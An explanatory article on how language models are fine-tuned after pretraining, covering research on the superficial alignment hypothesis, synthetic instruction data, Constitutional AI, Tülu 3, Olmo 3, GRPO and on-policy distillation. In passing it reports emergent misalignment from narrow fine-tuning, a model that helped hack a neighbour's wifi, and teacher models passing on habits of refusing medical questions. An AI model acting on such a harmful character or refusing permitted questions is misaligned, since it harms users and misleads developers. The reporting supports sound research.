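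One of their experiments had the opposite result. When they trained the same LLaMA on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%. ChatGPT wrote these examples, so the model may have learned some facts from it. The model may also have learned to give the few-word answers that the test requires, which would have raised its score without any new knowledge.

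### Does reasoning improve with more examples?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that the earlier experiments had mostly tested chat, where style matters most, and had relied on judges' preferences. They chose tasks with right answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where they had enough data, and fitted the results with a power law:

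$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the score on the task, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. The formula must stop holding at some point, since no score can exceed 100%. It fitted mathematics, programming and multi-step questions better than it fitted general instruction following.

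They then trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and, separately, on the same number of examples for a particular task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on LIMA's data got 14.7% right and the one trained on mathematics got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model 0.24% of the time.

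Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the models' wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500.

Except for style, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a small set of examples is enough. They are weaker evidence that training created a new ability, because a base model may know how to solve a problem and still often fail to do so. For example, the word "Okay" nearly doubled Olmo's accuracy in mathematics without any training. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning is less superficial than the token comparisons implied.

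A further experiment addressed the claim that knowledge comes only from pretraining. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a question that required the model to know about it and take one more step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most streamed song of 2023. They tested the base model and a copy that had practised this kind of reasoning on older facts:

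| How the model got the news | Base model | Copy trained to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 37% | 55% |
| The event placed in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Fine-tuning clearly added knowledge, so it is false that models learn everything during pretraining. But LIMA claims only that a model's knowledge and capabilities are learned "almost entirely" during pretraining, and learning 100 facts in fine-tuning is consistent with that.

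Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but the table only partly supports this. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-trained model's by 28, too small a difference to be meaningful with 100 questions. When the event was in the prompt, the gains were 22 and 44 points. Training in reasoning seems to have helped the model use a fact in its prompt more than it helped the model store one.

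### What changes inside the network?

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also compared models' internals before and after fine-tuning. The researchers studied Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters because each has a published version with supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers measured how similarly each model's two versions represented the same inputs at each layer. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

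In the largest OLMo 2 model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers did their own fine-tuning, the parameters also changed most near the final layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the final layer changed about twice as much as the early ones, though this measure covered only the attention parameters.

The top layers are closest to the choice of the next token, so we would expect large changes there if tuning mostly adjusts wording. But the size of a change doesn't show how much it matters. To test how much each part of the stack matters, the researchers trained only one part at a time on mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Training only the top fifth of the smallest model gave 13.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 19% for training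 all layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training a single fifth from the middle region gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers.

So the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train, at least for mathematics. This is consistent with the top layers mainly handling the form of an answer and the middle layers doing more to work out its content. An attempt to confirm this by swapping layers between the two versions was inconclusive. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, swapping a block of layers in one OLMo 2 model changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to mean much.

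Chopra studied individual internal features by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and calling software tools, and comparing the model's activations before and after. *Activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, are hard to interpret directly. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, and people can describe many of these features in words.

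The raw activations hardly changed. Their cosine similarity before and after training, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, never fell below 0.96. The features changed much more, with a similarity of only 0.557 in a late layer after training on logical inference. Some of the affected features were unrelated to the task, so the training had side effects that a comparison of raw activations would not show.

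A low similarity between features may not mean that the model works very differently. A feature switches on only when its input passes a threshold, so a small shift can turn many features on or off. The dictionary also came from the model before fine-tuning, so it may describe the fine-tuned model less accurately. Chopra concludes that training on refusals has an unusually large effect on early layers. But refusal training changed the early layer slightly less than training on logical inference or mathematics did, according to the similarity scores.

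A more important limit for the superficial alignment hypothesis is that Chopra started from a version of Gemma that already had instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows what further fine-tuning does to an assistant, not how a base model becomes one.

### Do demonstrations select a character?

A related view holds that demonstrations select a character that the base model can already play. It builds on the idea that a prompt is the start of an unknown document. The model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and training on thousands of polite, informed answers makes it far more likely to write as a helpful one. The essay *Simulators* and the experiment in *The Assistant Axis* both fit this view.

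This view explains some results that a change of format does not. A character comes with traits that nobody demonstrated, so training on one subject should affect behaviour on others. This happened with the 80 answers in PALMS, and also in emergent misalignment, where the effect was harmful. The view also accounts for Gudibande and colleagues' results, because a model can imitate an expert convincingly without having the expert's knowledge.

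Some of the evidence fits less well with the idea that the model learns a character. Hewitt and colleagues' three rules describe no character, yet they made a base model answer many requests. Perhaps the model only needed to answer once and stop. A model that had learned to be a responsible person should refuse to help with a burglary however someone phrases the request, but in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, refusals learned from questions carried over poorly to requests phrased as instructions. When a model that learns about invented towns starts making mistakes about Milan, interference between stored facts explains the mistakes better than a change of character does.

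Two kinds of result would count more heavily against the view. The first is if researchers suppressed a model's internal representation of the assistant and its helpful behaviour stayed the same, since the character would then not be producing that behaviour. In the emergent misalignment experiment, a similar test, blocking the character directions during training prevented the misbehaviour, as the view predicts, but the experiment concerned a harmful character in one model. The second is if demonstrations gave a model an ability that it never showed as a base model, even with good prompts and many attempts. The steady gains in reasoning could be such a case, but Raghavendra and colleagues measured average accuracy and did not check whether the base model could sometimes solve the same problems.

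## Are human-written demonstrations still used?

Developers still use human-written demonstrations, but usually as a small part of much larger datasets in which other models wrote most of the responses. If a base model can already do most of the tasks in the demonstrations, it can also write many of the demonstrations.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had base GPT-3 write its own training data. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one solved example, and repeated four steps:

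1. GPT-3 received eight instructions, six from people and two from earlier rounds, and added new ones.
2. Using solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks and others.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and a response for each instruction. For classification, it chose the label first and then wrote an input to fit. Otherwise most inputs got the same label.
4. Software removed broken examples and instructions too similar to existing ones. The rest joined the pool.

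The first step relies on the same habit that made GPT-3 unhelpful with the frog story.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with a reference answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which was trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

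The data had too many wrong responses to have taught GPT-3 much about answering correctly. But most of the flawed examples had the right format or were partly correct, and base GPT-3 had scored so low partly because it rambled and didn't stop when it should have.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the same 175 seeds but had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers blind and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

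This is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alpaca depended on far more human work than its 175 seed tasks, because OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003 on human judgments. Alpaca also seemed to hallucinate more than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. Its good style made it look more knowledgeable than it was, as with the models that imitated ChatGPT.

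In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used web text as the responses. People had written this text, though not as demonstrations, and a model wrote an instruction that each text could answer. The model then selected the best pairs for training. On the Alpaca leaderboard, their LLaMA model, after two rounds, beat every other LLaMA-based model that had not learned from a stronger model.

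### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Anthropic's method for harmlessness replaced human-written responses with a short list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. In one example, the prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model named an app that would do it. They then asked the model to criticize its response according to one of the principles, and it wrote that hacking was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. Finally, they asked for a rewrite, which advised against hacking. They repeated the critique and rewrite up to four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a base model on all the rewrites.

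People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. To keep the new model helpful, the researchers added two responses from the helpful model to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people. The training responses to the harmful and ordinary prompts totaled about a million, none of them written by a person. People wrote the 16 principles, a few examples of criticism and revision, and 56% of the prompts. The helpful model had also been trained on human comparisons.

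Crowdworkers found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the base model. It was still more harmful than a model trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. The researchers then added a reinforcement learning stage in which a model also judged harmlessness.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewrites were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism worked almost as well. The researchers kept the criticisms because they might make the process easier to inspect.

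### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 examples:

| Type of example | Share | Who wrote most of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.6% | GPT-4o |
| Programming | 15.1% | Models |
| General chat | 12.4% | GPT-4, answering real users |
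| Safety and refusals | 11.8% | Models |
| Knowledge | 11.2% | People, in older academic datasets |
| Many languages | 10.6% | People, in the Aya dataset |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 3.2% | GPT-4o |

To get varied problems, the team gave GPT-4o about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem to suit each one. The team kept existing responses written by people or leading models and generally replaced those from weaker models.

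By these counts, volunteers, paid annotators, Aya's contributors and the team itself account for roughly 12% of the examples. Adding FLAN's academic data brings the human share to about 22%. General chat responses written by people, which most resemble OpenAI's demonstrations, make up less than 2%, but there are 16,872 of them, more than OpenAI's 12,725. This kind of data is still used, but alongside far more machine-written data than before.

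After SFT, the team used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss from InstructGPT with a different score. A response scores highly if the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, assigns it a higher probability than the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, did. The constant $\beta$ scales the score. The last stage was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards a response only if a program can confirm that it is correct.

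The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had these scores after each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (exact constraints) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred responses) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
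| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| **Average of all 12 tests** | **60.6** | **64.7** | **65.1** |

DPO improved mathematics scores and made the judge much more likely to prefer the model's responses, but programming and safety scores were highest after SFT alone. Factual recall didn't change. The 70-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 72.6 after SFT to 76.2 after DPO, and stayed at 76.2 after the next training stage. The 405-billion-parameter model, evaluated on a slightly different set of tests, averaged 77.5, 79.6 and 80.7 after the same three stages.

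The choice of base model could matter more than the later training stages. After SFT on the same data, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B scored 56.4 on MATH, well above the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's final score.

The institute's next project, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), includes its own base models. The version that answers directly had about 2.1 million SFT examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the data. These include 302,406 chats and 227,579 examples of using software tools. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the data's sources. The data also include 69 "hardcoded" examples, of a kind that the Tülu team wrote by hand.

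Another version, Olmo 3 Think, was trained on long machine-written reasoning before DPO and RLVR. The latest 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 4.6% for the OLMo 2 instruction model of the same size. But it scored lower on PopQA, 30.9% against 37.2%. The new recipe clearly taught or brought out reasoning, but it didn't add factual knowledge.

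### Can developers skip the demonstrations?

For problems with checkable answers, developers can skip SFT. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came only from rules that checked whether the answer was correct and whether the response had the required format.

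The algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), generates several responses to each problem and reinforces those that do better than the rest of the group. In the version used by Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a response's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is essentially

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r_{-i}}{\sigma}$$

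Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the whole group's rewards. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1.79 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.60. If all 16 are wrong, the group provides no signal.

Skipping SFT works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% will. A few demonstrations can make a rare behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

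*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. A reward for correct answers does not discourage switching between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style, then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then did another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, which combined the model's own best reasoning with other material such as writing tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek restored supervised training mainly to make the model pleasant and useful for general purposes.

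Ettinger and colleagues released several Olmo models that also went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They did this partly because earlier experiments used base models with training data that wasn't public. If the test problems were already in that data, even meaningless rewards can seem to improve a model. However, Olmo's base models had already seen instructions and worked reasoning late in pretraining, so they had learned from demonstrations even without SFT.

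### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning on tasks such as a card game, then changed the rules. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, while SFT harmed it. But they also found that SFT was needed first, to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

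The success of dynamic fine-tuning in mathematics complicates this conclusion. It suggests that some of SFT's weakness comes from the usual loss function rather than from learning by example.

Reinforcement learning can also damage behaviour that it doesn't reward, as Raj and colleagues found with Evon, a model their company, Gnani.AI, built for English and eight Indian languages. After SFT, Evon almost always answered in the language requested. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on four kinds of task, with no reward for using the right language. On one test, which involved finding answers in Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers that remained in the right script, so Evon could apparently still read the passages, although those may have been the easier questions.

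Its mathematics score rose from 51.0% to 85.8% in the same training, also largely because of format. The test required the final answer in a marked box, and the model's greater use of boxes accounts for 94% of the gain. Accuracy among boxed answers barely changed. A large improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore come from the kind of formatting habit that demonstrations teach.

In an unreleased version, the team added a reward for using the right language, among other changes. Its score on that reading test rose from 36.5 after SFT to 50.4, whereas the released model's score had fallen to 17.2.

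### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation, like SFT on human demonstrations, gives a model no practice with its own mistakes. DAgger addresses this by having an expert correct the learner's own attempts. That would be too much work for human labelers, but another model can do it at every token.

Lambert describes the result as *on-policy distillation*. The smaller model, or student, writes a response, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then minimizes

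$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student gave the word it chose a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.15. In a common implementation, that word gets a signal of log(0.15/0.60) = −1.39, which makes it less likely next time. A reward for a correct final answer gives one number for the whole response, but this method gives one for every token.

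Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation. Distillation can use several teachers, each with its own specialty. A model can also teach itself if the teacher copy gets a hint or a correct solution that the student copy doesn't.

Raj and colleagues used the method to repair a model. Reinforcement learning against a model judge had improved one version of Evon in programming and general knowledge, but the model had begun to wrap short answers in sentences and often failed to translate into English. Using an earlier version as the teacher restored 81% of the lost abilities.

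### What people still write in 2026

Lambert's November 2026 edition concludes that machine-written responses have "largely won" for SFT, because strong models write better responses at scale than most people can. Some of the hardest reasoning problems are exceptions.

Most current datasets are so large that it is hard to imagine people writing them. In October 2026, Raj and colleagues reported about 12.5 million rows in Evon's first SFT phase, 14.7 million in the second and 15.2 million in the third. They estimate that the selected version had about 15 billion scored token positions in the third phase. OpenAI's demonstrations for GPT-3 had about 550,000 response tokens.

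People are more important for judging responses than for writing demonstrations. Human preference data costs at least $1 per comparison, sometimes more than $10, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. Academic experiments often find that human and model judgments work about equally well, but Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Professional annotators produce the preference data for the most popular models. People also have to create the tests and correct answers used to measure whether a model has improved.

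Specialists can also contribute knowledge to training through a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response to one prompt. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period. A model scores responses against the list, and reinforcement learning uses the scores. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can't check. But models now write many of the rubrics. Lambert prints one prompt for generating 7 to 20 criteria from a science question and a reference answer, so an expert might contribute only that answer.

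The Aya and Polish projects hired or recruited people to write demonstrations in smaller languages, but newer projects often translate existing data instead. Evon's developers translated the ordinary prose in their data and left code, mathematics and tool commands unchanged.

Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, did much the same for Slovene. They tuned their model, GaMS3, on almost 200,000 SFT examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each wrote about half of the main Slovene instruction dataset, using an adapted version of Self-Instruct with no human-written seeds. Most of the chat data was Qwen3's responses to real users' prompts, translated into Slovene. The only data the team describes as written by people for the project are 459 safety prompts and some questions about the Slovene language.

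GaMS3 performed about as well as GPT-4o when Slovene speakers compared models. Machine-written data was evidently good enough to achieve this, although the model had first trained on a lot of ordinary Slovene text. Human judgment was scarcer than machine-written data. Vreš and colleagues could not use RLHF because they lacked Slovene preference data, and Evon's developers had not checked their judge against the preferences of Indian-language speakers.

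### Errors, variety and values

A student model may learn its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. An early version of GaMS3 often called itself "Qwen", and the team had to replace 694 conversations that contained the name. This was easy to fix because software can search for a name, but a teacher's political slant or habit of refusing certain medical questions would be much harder to find.

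Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while machine data has little noise but more bias. The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. Different mistakes by 40 labelers partly cancel out, but when one teacher model makes the same mistake in 10,000 responses, the student model is consistently trained on it.

Another concern is *model collapse*, in which repeated training on a model's own outputs makes rare facts and styles disappear and lets small errors grow. Lambert replies that this mostly happens with unfiltered, repetitive data from a single model, and that developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human text, using several teachers and removing duplicates and poor responses. The strong test scores of models like Olmo 3 support this reply, although a model can score well in mathematics and still tell every story in the same way.

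Responsibility for the values a model learns is also harder to assign. With InstructGPT, one could point to about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. A model trained on GPT-4o's responses picks up some of OpenAI's decisions about what to refuse and how to discuss politics, but neither OpenAI nor its labelers made those decisions with the new model's users in mind.

Bai and colleagues answer part of this well by pointing out that anyone can read 16 principles and object to them, while nobody can read tens of thousands of human judgments and work out what a model will learn from them. But they admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and think a wider group should develop such principles in future. Publishing the principles also doesn't determine how a model will interpret them. Ordinary distillation provides no such list unless the developer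 writes one and checks the teacher model's responses against it.
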